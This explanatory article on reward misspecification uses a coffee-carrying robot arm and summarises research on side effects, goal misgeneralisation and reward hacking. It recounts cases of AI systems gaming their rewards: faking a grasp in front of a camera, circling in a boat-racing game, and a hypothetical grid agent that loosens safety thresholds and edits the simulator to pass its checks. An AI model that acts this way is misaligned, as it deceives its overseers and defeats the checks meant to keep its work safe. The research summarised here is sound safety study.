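# Why fixed reward functions fail in new situations, and the case for letting users decide what a robot optimises

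## What a reward function is, and how it can leave something out

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or each course of action. A robot using it looks for the behaviour with the highest number and carries it out. The designer, the person or company that builds the robot, writes the rule before the robot starts work. The user is whoever the robot later works for or beside, and users often care about things the designer never thought to include.

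Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee from one end of a table to the other. Its designer wrote a reward that counts only the length of the path and the tilt of the cup. If the user leaves a laptop open in the middle of the table, the shortest path runs over the keyboard, and the arm takes it because nothing in the reward penalises passing over a laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, worked with a real arm that carried a cup over a laptop because it did not measure distance from the laptop.

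### States, features and weights

A state describes everything relevant at one moment, which here means the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and the other objects. An action is what the arm does next, such as a small turn of one joint. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task.

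To score a trajectory, the designer first chooses some features, which are measured aspects of it, and then gives each feature a weight, which is the number that fixes how much the feature counts. The reward is the sum of weights times features. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write this as

r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

where ξ is the trajectory, each φ is a feature and each w is a weight.

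Suppose the coffee robot loses 1 point per metre of path and 0.1 points per degree of average tilt. The straight path is 1.0 metre long with 2 degrees of tilt, so it scores −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2. A detour around the laptop is 1.4 metres long with the same tilt and scores −1.6, so the robot takes the straight path. If the cup tilted by 20 degrees on average along that path, the score would drop to −3.0, so the arm keeps the cup level.

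A reward of this kind can leave the laptop out in two ways. The robot may measure how close the cup comes to the laptop but give that feature a weight of zero, which someone can fix by changing one number. Or the robot may have no such feature, and then no choice of weights will help. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give a simulated arm four relevant features for the coffee task: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person and how upright the cup is. They note that features can come from an engineer, a learning algorithm or a language model that reads a description of the task. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes somebody has specified the relevant features before deployment, whatever their source. Bobu and colleagues call a complete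 list impossible for real-world tasks.

### The true reward and the proxy

The true reward is the reward function that would capture everything the person cares about, and nobody has it written down. The proxy reward is the one the designer wrote and gave to the robot. Suppose the true reward matches the proxy on length and tilt but also subtracts 2 points for every metre the cup travels above a laptop.

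| Path | Length (m) | Tilt (°) | Metres above laptop | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight across | 1.0 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Around the laptop | 1.4 | 2 | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Straight across, cup leaning | 1.0 | 20 | 0.4 | −3.0 | −3.8 |

The proxy ranks the straight path above the detour, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. This is a misspecification, a difference between proxy and true reward that changes which behaviour is best. Many differences don't change the best behaviour. If the missing weight on the laptop were only 0.5 points per metre, the straight path would have a true reward of −1.4 and would still beat the detour. With these numbers, the omission changes the best path only when the missing weight exceeds 1 point per metre.

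Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the same point with a robot that can clean three rooms, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy reward thatHeading counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is harmless, because it never ranks a set of rooms above one that is truly worth more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is harmful, because it ranks the attic alone (true value 1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (true value 2). Both proxies are incomplete, and to tell which one is harmful you need the true values, which the designer has failed to write down.

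Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalised the problem of choosing a proxy. Their framework has an agent (any robot or program that acts), a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores how well the agent's life went. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness across those environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function. In one of their simulations, a creature gained a point of fitness for every time step in which it was not hungry. Thirst did not reduce its fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely hunger-based reward also penalised thirst.

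A proxy can differ from the true reward for good reasons, as when the extra term helped the simulated creature, which was a limited learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the set-up but made the designer the limited one, because she makes mistakes. In their version of the reward design problem, the designer has in mind a training environment, meaning the situations in which she develops and tests the reward, and some expectation of how the robot will respond to any reward she writes. She has to pick a proxy that makes the robot behave in a way that scores well on the true reward *in that environment*. If the coffee robot's designer tests it only on tables without laptops, the fourth column of the table above is zero for every path, so the two rewards agree exactly and she has solved her problem.

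### Side effects, reward hacking and bad generalisation

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes negative side effects as one way a written objective can go wrong. A negative side effect is harm to something the objective leaves out. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could still damage the walls, the electrical sockets or any number of other things in the room.

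In reward hacking, the robot scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. If the designer adds a bonus each time the cup reaches the far end of the table, an arm can collect it repeatedly by moving the same cup back and forth, without serving any coffee. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar real case, in which a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race. In another case from the paper, people judged on a screen whether a robot hand was holding an object, and the hand learned to sit between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

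A robot that causes a side effect does its job but damages something else in the process, while a robot that hacks its reward increases its score without doing the job.

Not everyone makes this distinction. Skalse and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor true reward, including the laptop case. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the robot may also choose at random among its actions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find that too restrictive and compare the robot with ordinary behaviour instead. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, as average speed correlates with good traffic flow when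 people drive normally. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy. If people normally carry coffee around laptops, for a true reward of −1.6, and the robot carries it over the laptop, for −2.0, this definition also counts the laptop case as a hack.

The older distinction between side effects and reward hacking is more useful for a kitchen robot because they need different fixes. To fix a side effect, designers need to add the missing term to the reward function. If the robot is hacking its reward, they need to change an existing term or the surroundings that let the robot exploit it.

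Some failures occur even when the written reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a platform game, CoinRun, in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program generally ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, which during training was equivalent to getting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

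Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that this label fits only if the system stays competent. Their program had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the program followed it anyway and accumulated negative reward. When they instead turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as an ordinary breakdown.

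A coffee robot could fail in the same way if it were given the full true reward, including the laptop penalty, but trained only on tables where the laptop stands on the left. It may learn to swing to the right every time, and so move over a laptop that someone has put on that side.

In principle, a designer can tell misgeneralisation from a misspecified reward by scoring the bad trajectory with the reward they wrote. If the score is high, the reward is at fault, and if it is low, the policy is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that formal work on misgeneralisation has not defined "low". The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, when a policy generalises badly from a reward that was already wrong.

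### What one choice reveals about a reward

If the written reward may be wrong, a robot needs another way to find out what people care about. In most proposals, it watches what people choose. This requires a mathematical model of how people choose and a mathematical rule for learning from their choices.

The usual model is noisily rational choice: people pick better options more often, though not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out the general formula. When a person chooses between the detour and the straight path, it becomes

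P(detour) = exp(β · r(detour)) / [exp(β · r(detour)) + exp(β · r(straight))]

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and β says how reliably the person picks the better option. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, multiplied by β.

The robot learns by Bayesian updating. It starts with a probability for each reward function it considers possible. After observing a person's choice, it multiplies each probability by the probability that someone with that reward function would have made that choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are called the posterior.

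Suppose the robot considers two reward functions, one in which the laptop does not matter and one that deducts 2 points per metre for it. It starts out 90 percent sure that the laptop does not matter. The user sees both paths and picks the detour. The detour is better by 0.4 points if the laptop matters (−1.6 against −2.0) and worse by 0.4 if it does not (−1.6 against −1.2). With β = 5, a user who cares about the laptop picks the detour 88 percent of the time, and a user who does not picks it 12 percent of the time. Multiplying the robot's starting probabilities by these figures gives 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088 and 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.108. After rescaling so that the two results add up to 1, the probability that the laptop matters rises from 10 percent to about 45 percent. A second choice of the same kind would raise it to 86 percent.

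| β | Picks detour if laptop matters | Picks detour if it does not | Posterior that laptop matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 45% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 99.7% |

The user made the same choice in every row. At β = 0 the robot assumes that people choose at random, so it learns nothing. At β = 20 it is nearly certain of the user's preference after one choice. A robot with β set too high will therefore mistake slips for firm preferences, while setting it too low means the robot barely learns. β is also not a pure measure of rationality. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its value depends on the units of reward, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

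*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives this formula from a few axioms, one of which is that adding an irrelevant option should not change the relative odds of the others. The derivation makes the formula a tidy design choice, but it is not evidence that people behave this way. Researchers usually fix one β for all of a person's choices, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for varying it with how reliable each choice is likely to be.

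The calculation also worked only because one of the candidate reward functions had a laptop term. A robot's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can consider. Without the laptop term, that space would hold only one candidate, which would have a probability of 100 percent whatever the user picked, and the robot could only treat the detour as a mistake. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example: a designer may not know how a user wants the robot to treat the belongings in their home.

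There are three main positions on what to do when a reward function leaves out the laptop. The first is that designers should write and test rewards better. The second is that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant, an approach called inverse reward design. The third is that the user should decide what the robot optimises, for instance by pushing the arm away from the laptop and letting the robot learn from the correction. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether designers can find omissions before deployment, whether a robot can detect that its objective lacks something, and whether users' signals are more reliable than a designer's reward. They also disagree about whose preference should prevail when user and designer want different things.

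## Why a reward that passed its tests fails in a new situation

Supporters of all three positions agree on four ways a reward function can pass every test and still cause harm later. A feature may never have varied during testing. Two measurements that agreed in testing may later diverge. A learned detector may receive input unlike its training data. Or the robot may improve the things its reward includes while making the things it omits worse. Researchers have also proved theorems about how bad the results can get, but these rely on stronger assumptions, only some of which hold for a robot arm in a kitchen.

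### A feature that never varied

Suppose the coffee robot works at a larger table, marked out in squares. The straight path is 10 squares long and the detour is 13, and the reward deducts 1 point per square. If someone leaves a laptop in the middle, the straight path passes over it for 4 squares. The designer could give each of those squares a weight of 0 or −2.

| Situation | Laptop weight | Straight path | Detour | Robot takes |
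| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test table, no laptop | 0 | −10 | −13 | Straight path |
| Test table, no laptop | −2 | −10 | −13 | Straight path |
| User's table, laptop | 0 | −10 | −13 | Straight path |
| User's table, laptop | −2 | −18 | −13 | Detour |

On the test table the laptop feature is zero for both paths, so its weight has no effect. Even a weight of +5 would pass the test, although at the user's table it would give the straight path a score of +10 and make the robot seek out laptops. The designer can't learn the right weight by testing on more empty tables. At the user's table, the robot takes the detour only if the laptop penalty exceeds 0.75 points per square, because the detour loses 3 extra points and avoids 4 squares of laptop.

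A designer can also include a feature in every test and learn nothing about its weight. If both paths across the test table passed over 4 squares of laptop, a weight of −2 would lower both scores by 8, and the straight path would still score higher. To learn about a feature's weight, the designer needs tests in which the available paths contain different amounts of that feature.

A robot that learns its reward from people can have the same problem. If a user demonstrates the task only on empty tables, every weight the reward could give to laptops predicts the demonstrations equally well, so Bayesian updating doesn't change the robot's probabilities for that weight. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues built their Lavaland experiments, described in a later section, around a terrain that was missing from the training map.

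### Two measurements that came apart

Suppose the designer has no way to detect laptops, but in her test kitchen the laptop always stands in front of a seated person. She penalises passing close to the person, so the robot avoids the laptop too. At the user's home, someone gets up to answer the door and leaves the laptop behind. Nothing in the reward now keeps the robot away from that part of the table. In testing, being near the person always meant being near the laptop, so the designer had no evidence about which one to penalise.

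Here a change in the surroundings separated the two measurements, but the robot's own optimisation can also separate them, especially when the reward gives points for a step that usually leads to the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this with an agent that moves between three states. It waits in a common state, which earns nothing. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, which loses it 1 point, and then a goal worth a large reward, before it returns to waiting.

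Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 time in 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. The full cycle now earns 21 proxy points, or about 0.21 per step, but the agent can earn 1 proxy point per step by staying in the intermediate state, so it stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

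Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state example even a slight confusion of means and ends produces the worst outcome, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The theorem covers only this example, but they point to a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. A program with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because that function gave it points for being close to success.

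How much harm this does depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how well the true goal is met as an optimiser selects for higher proxy scores. If very large errors are rare compared with very large true values, a high score is still a good sign that the true goal is being met. As large errors become more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then makes the true outcome worse. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

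### A learned detector on unfamiliar inputs

The designer could instead train a neural network to find laptops in camera images and use its output as a feature. Training constrains that output on the images in the training set, but much less on images unlike them. For example, the line y = x and the curve y = x² both pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at x = 3 they give 3 and 9. Someone who had seen only those two points could not tell which was right. A network with millions of adjustable numbers has far more ways to fit its data.

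If all the training photographs show open grey laptops, the network may not recognise a closed one covered in stickers. Detectors often cope with unfamiliar objects, but the designer can't find out whether hers does by running more tests on open grey laptops.

A better planner can cause more damage with the same detector, because it compares more paths and encounters more of the detector's errors. Suppose the detector overlooks the laptop on 1 path in 1,000. A robot that compares 10 paths has about a 1 percent chance of encountering such an error. A robot that compares 10,000 paths will encounter about ten, and it will favour them because a path over an overlooked laptop looks short and safe.

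*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, high scores from a learned reward correlate with real quality. Once training pushes the model's outputs outside the data the reward was built on, the scores mostly reflect superficial signs of quality. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a test that ended before the collapse would have missed the failure.

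### Optimisation takes from what the reward leaves out

In the examples so far, the robot accidentally harmed things its reward function left out. In other cases, the robot earns more reward by harming them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this.

The state of the world in their model is a list of L attributes. The person's true utility, a number for how good the state is, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy for the true utility that counts only some of the attributes, and it changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go.

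They prove (Theorem 1) that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the world would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose all four start at 5, which uses exactly 100, and none can fall below 0.

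| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1 while true utility falls from 20 to about 14.1. True utility falls by half a point during the proxy's first 2-point rise, but by nearly 2 points during its last 0.14-point rise.

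The starting point also matters. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, the squares again add up to 100 and true utility is 16. Optimising the same proxy raises true utility to 20, when all four attributes reach 5, and then lowers it to 14.1. A company that checked the results early would conclude the system was working.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough takes true utility down to a given level or below, however low that level is. The first is that the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that an attribute omitted from the proxy has a low enough minimum value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, conversely, if the compactness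 condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

A smaller example than the recommender can show an unlimited loss. The recommender's resource limit makes sense only for values of 0 or more, because an attribute at −5 would use as much as one at 5. Suppose instead that true utility is x + y, the limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and both attributes start at 0. If the proxy counts only x, the robot can never raise x above about 0.69, but it gets closest by pushing y to its floor. True utility ends at about −9.3 if that floor is −10, and at about −99.3 if it is −100. Each further drop in y frees less room for x, but the robot keeps lowering y because the proxy doesn't count it.

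The theorem would not apply if the trade-off stayed constant. Suppose true utility is x + y and the limit is x + y ≤ 10. A robot that moves everything into x leaves true utility at 10. When there are diminishing returns or rising costs, the robot does damage by continuing to make trades long after they stop being worthwhile. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) connects the result to an older argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimising a slightly altered description of human values would produce a world without value.

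A robot arm carrying coffee fits the model poorly. It stops optimising once it finds the shortest path, and it can ruin a laptop only once. It also has no reason to touch a vase in the corner, because breaking the vase would not shorten the path. The theorem fits a recommender better, since a recommender can keep adjusting what people see for years. The direction of the effect still applies to the arm: an object left out of the reward is at risk when it stands between the robot and a higher score.

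#### Changing the proxy over time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any increase in a suitably chosen proxy then also increases true utility. They acknowledge that this is hard, because the robot would have to protect things nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for a human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot could destroy an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the human had time to react. The only safe choice would be to switch the robot off immediately. The remedy therefore also assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when that frees resources for something in the proxy.

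With that assumption, the human should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently add the most true utility per unit of resource. Theorem 3 shows that small gains in such a proxy also increase true utility. The human can repeat the process as long as the robot doesn't change the world too much between updates. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. Revenue and engagement are the right proxy at first because their sensitivity is 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for the other two. When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the human should switch the system off. If the robot can also hold omitted attributes constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

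This is an argument against leaving a proxy unchanged, but it does not settle who should change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "human" for any designer and say the robot may be acting for a user, a designer or a company. Both a manufacturer that sends monthly software updates and a user who corrects the arm at the table fit the model. Whoever changes the proxy must know which attributes matter most at that moment and act before the robot has gone too far. The model leaves out human error and disagreement between people.

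### How complete a proxy has to be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when a robot optimises an incomplete proxy as far as it can. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any incomplete proxy can be unhackable, and therefore safe however far the robot optimises it.

In the cleaning robot example, the proxy reward that omits only the kitchen stops being harmless once the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90 percent of the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.9, so it ranks the attic policy higher, even though their true values are 1 and 1.9.

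Their Theorem 1 generalises this to any collection of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the collection includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it. There, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank the policies in the same order or at least one reward is constant.

A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its score is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so each reward function has a direction of change in the counts that raises the score fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small change in the counts raises one score and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that score close to the maximum, because they also contain an open set, which leaves room for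 such a change.

Finite collections of policies are an exception. The 2022 theorem stated that if at least two of the policies have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line.

For example, three policies might clean only the attic, with probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Any reward function ranks them in that order, in the reverse order, or all equal, so a proxy cannot treat two of them as equal while preferring the third. With only two policies, the exception always fails because two points always lie on a line. The correction is minor because it rules out only unusual collections of policies.

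The exception applies to a robot that chooses from a fixed list of planned paths, because such a robot has finitely many policies. However, the theorem only guarantees that some safe incomplete proxy exists, which gives the designer no reason to think that hers is safe. In a summary post titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse explains that the exception works essentially by altering the true reward very slightly, and expects it to help little in practice.

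A more serious limitation is that the definition is very strict. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny and the robot would never find either policy. The definition also counts harmless reversals, in which a policy with a low proxy score turns out to be very good. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider unlikely. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who built flawed proxies for several environments and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, but the joints of a real robot arm move continuously.

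A graded definition would ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops one for a related problem, in which the robot has the right reward but predicts the effects of its actions wrongly. It counts a reversal only if one policy scores higher under the correct predictions, the other scores higher under the mistaken ones, and both gaps exceed a set tolerance. A robot with an imperfect model can avoid such reversals by planning only a short way ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, planning fewer than √(tolerance ÷ prediction error) steps ahead is enough. That limit is 10 steps for a tolerance of 1 point and a prediction error of 1 percent.

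### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive the minimum amount of information a safe reward would need to contain. An objective is consequentialist, in their terms, if it scores outcomes without regard to the actions that produced them.

They define catastrophe by comparing a robot that lacks skill with one that lacks the right goal. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that fully optimises a randomly chosen reward function might change the world beyond recognition. They set a threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it a catastrophe, so a robot must be competent to cause one.

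Their Theorem 1 states that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

information ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D

Attainability is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the distance between the safety threshold and the result of optimising an arbitrary reward, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The two are multiplied because the designer needs to identify a long list of good outcomes, since any one of them may turn out to be impossible.

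Suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary reward yields about 0.01, and attainability is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is hardly prohibitive. The conclusion that safe objectives are out of reach depends on good outcomes being far rarer than this. Marklund and colleagues argue that they are, since describing a single outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the quantities for a real system.

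They also give a hypothetical example of such a failure. An agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing power cuts and passing safety simulations. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but the agent would have many other ways to raise its score.

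The result rests on several strong assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward.
- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one.
- The true reward is also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

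The assumption that outcomes are independent is plainly false for kitchens, since a person who dislikes coffee on one laptop will dislike it on another. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, but the groups remain independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping often won't reduce the burden much, because if one outcome is impossible, similar ones probably are too. An ordinary robot arm is also far less capable than the theorem requires.

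Their Theorem 3 is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the harmless starting point if the agent optimises it only gently. The paper adds to the earlier results an estimate of how much a fixed objective would have to convey and a proof that limited optimisation of a poor objective can be useful. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they suggest updating the objective as the agent works, but they leave open whether that would prevent catastrophe.

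### Why careful designers still leave things out

Even careful designers leave things out of a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", drawing on decades of work on contracts in economics and law. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, but almost no real contract does. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

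People who write rewards, like people who write contracts, cannot think of everything, and trying to think of more costs money. Suppose a rare hazard destroys a $1,000 laptop in 1 home out of 10,000, and finding and coding for it would cost the manufacturer $5,000. With 10,000 robots sold, the expected damage is $1,000, so leaving the hazard out is cheaper. With 100,000 robots sold, the expected damage is $10,000, so the extra work pays off. A designer can therefore sensibly leave out a hazard even though a user loses a laptop.

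Contracts omit some terms because a court cannot enforce what it cannot verify, just as a designer cannot reward what no available method can measure or learn. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a third party, such as a judge, fill it. A robot's designer may likewise plan to revise the reward after deployment.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some misspecification is bad drafting. If a designer forgot that people put laptops on tables, it would be hard to blame the limits of human foresight. The argument applies best to rare situations and to things that are hard to measure.

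Improving one part of a reward can also make a robot's overall behaviour worse, because rewarding what is easy to measure can lead to neglect of things that are hard to measure. Economists have long used the example of teachers who spend less time on creative problem-solving when their pay depends on test scores. It may be better to pay them a fixed salary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward speed, but not the courtesy towards other drivers that keeps traffic flowing, so she may get better driving by weakening the reward for speed.

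Incomplete contracts work reasonably well between people because social norms and the law fill in what the written terms leave out. Suppose a mover is hired to carry boxes across a room, and the contract doesn't mention the vase in her way. She walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A court would also probably read a duty of care into the agreement. A robot given the same written terms has none of these reasons to avoid the vase. A designer couldn't solve the problem by adding a rule about vases, since the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, breaking a vase may be acceptable, unless the vase is sacred to the people waiting for treatment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that listing all such norms in advance is as impossible as writing a complete contract.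 They propose building robots that can consult the norms of the people around them when their instructions don't cover a situation.

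## First position: designers should write and test rewards better

Supporters of the first position accept that designers will leave things out of any reward function, just as every contract is incomplete. But they think some reward functions, like some contracts, are much better written than others, and they want better methods for writing and testing them before release.

Designers have tools that users lack. A designer can simulate an arm reaching across thousands of tables and find that the reward has no penalty for damaging laptops, while a user discovers the omission when the robot ruins a real one. The designer also understands how the robot's planner responds when a weight in the reward changes. Once she corrects the reward, the company can send the correction to every robot it has sold.

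A reward that stays fixed after release is also easier to check. Anyone who reads the coffee robot's reward can see that it counts only path length and tilt. If each robot keeps learning in its owner's home, an inspector who tested one in January can't vouch for its behaviour in June, or for any other robot's.

Makers of driverless cars already have a legal duty of this kind. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their systems are safe enough by presenting a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the evidence must come from credible testing, such as simulation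 and track tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that authorities in the European Union test and approve a vehicle before sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own. Under either system, the vehicle has to stay the same long enough to be tested. These rules cover whole driving systems in road vehicles, so they support fixed rewards for household robots only by analogy.

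### Write, train, watch, revise

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes the usual process. The designer picks a few environments, meaning particular arrangements of objects and people, and writes a reward that produces good behaviour in all of them. Testing eventually reveals an environment where the robot behaves badly. She adds it to the set, revises the reward until it works in all of them, and keeps testing. If the robot learns its policy by practice, she has to retrain it after each revision.

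Suppose the coffee robot's designer tests it in three kitchens. The reward deducts 1 point for each square of the path, *a* points for each square over a laptop and *b* points for each square near a person. In each kitchen the arm can take one of two paths.

| Kitchen | Path the designer wants | Other path | Works if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 squares, all clear | 10 squares, 4 over a laptop | a > 0.75 |
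| 2 | 15 squares, all clear | 10 squares, 3 close to a person | b > 1.67 |
| 3 | 10 squares, 4 close to a person | 10 squares, 4 over a laptop | a > b |

She starts with a = 1 and b = 0, which works in kitchen 1. In kitchen 2 the arm brushes past the person, so she raises b to 2, but then the arm goes over the laptop in kitchen 3. Lowering b to 0.5 fixes that, but the arm brushes past the person in kitchen 2 again. The arm behaves correctly in all three kitchens only when she puts b back to 2 and raises a to 3. A real designer may have many more weights to set, and has many more kitchens to account for.

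### A separate reward for each environment

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a reward for one environment at a time. She might choose a = 1 and b = 0 for kitchen 1, a = 0 and b = 2 for kitchen 2, and a = 3 and b = 1 for kitchen 3. Each reward works in its own kitchen and fails in at least one of the others.

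The robot needs a single reward, and averaging the three won't do. The average is a = 1.33 and b = 1, which sends the arm past the person in kitchen 2. Ratner and colleagues instead treat each written reward as evidence about one true reward, using a model of the designer adapted from inverse reward design. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if the trajectory it produces scores well on the true reward:

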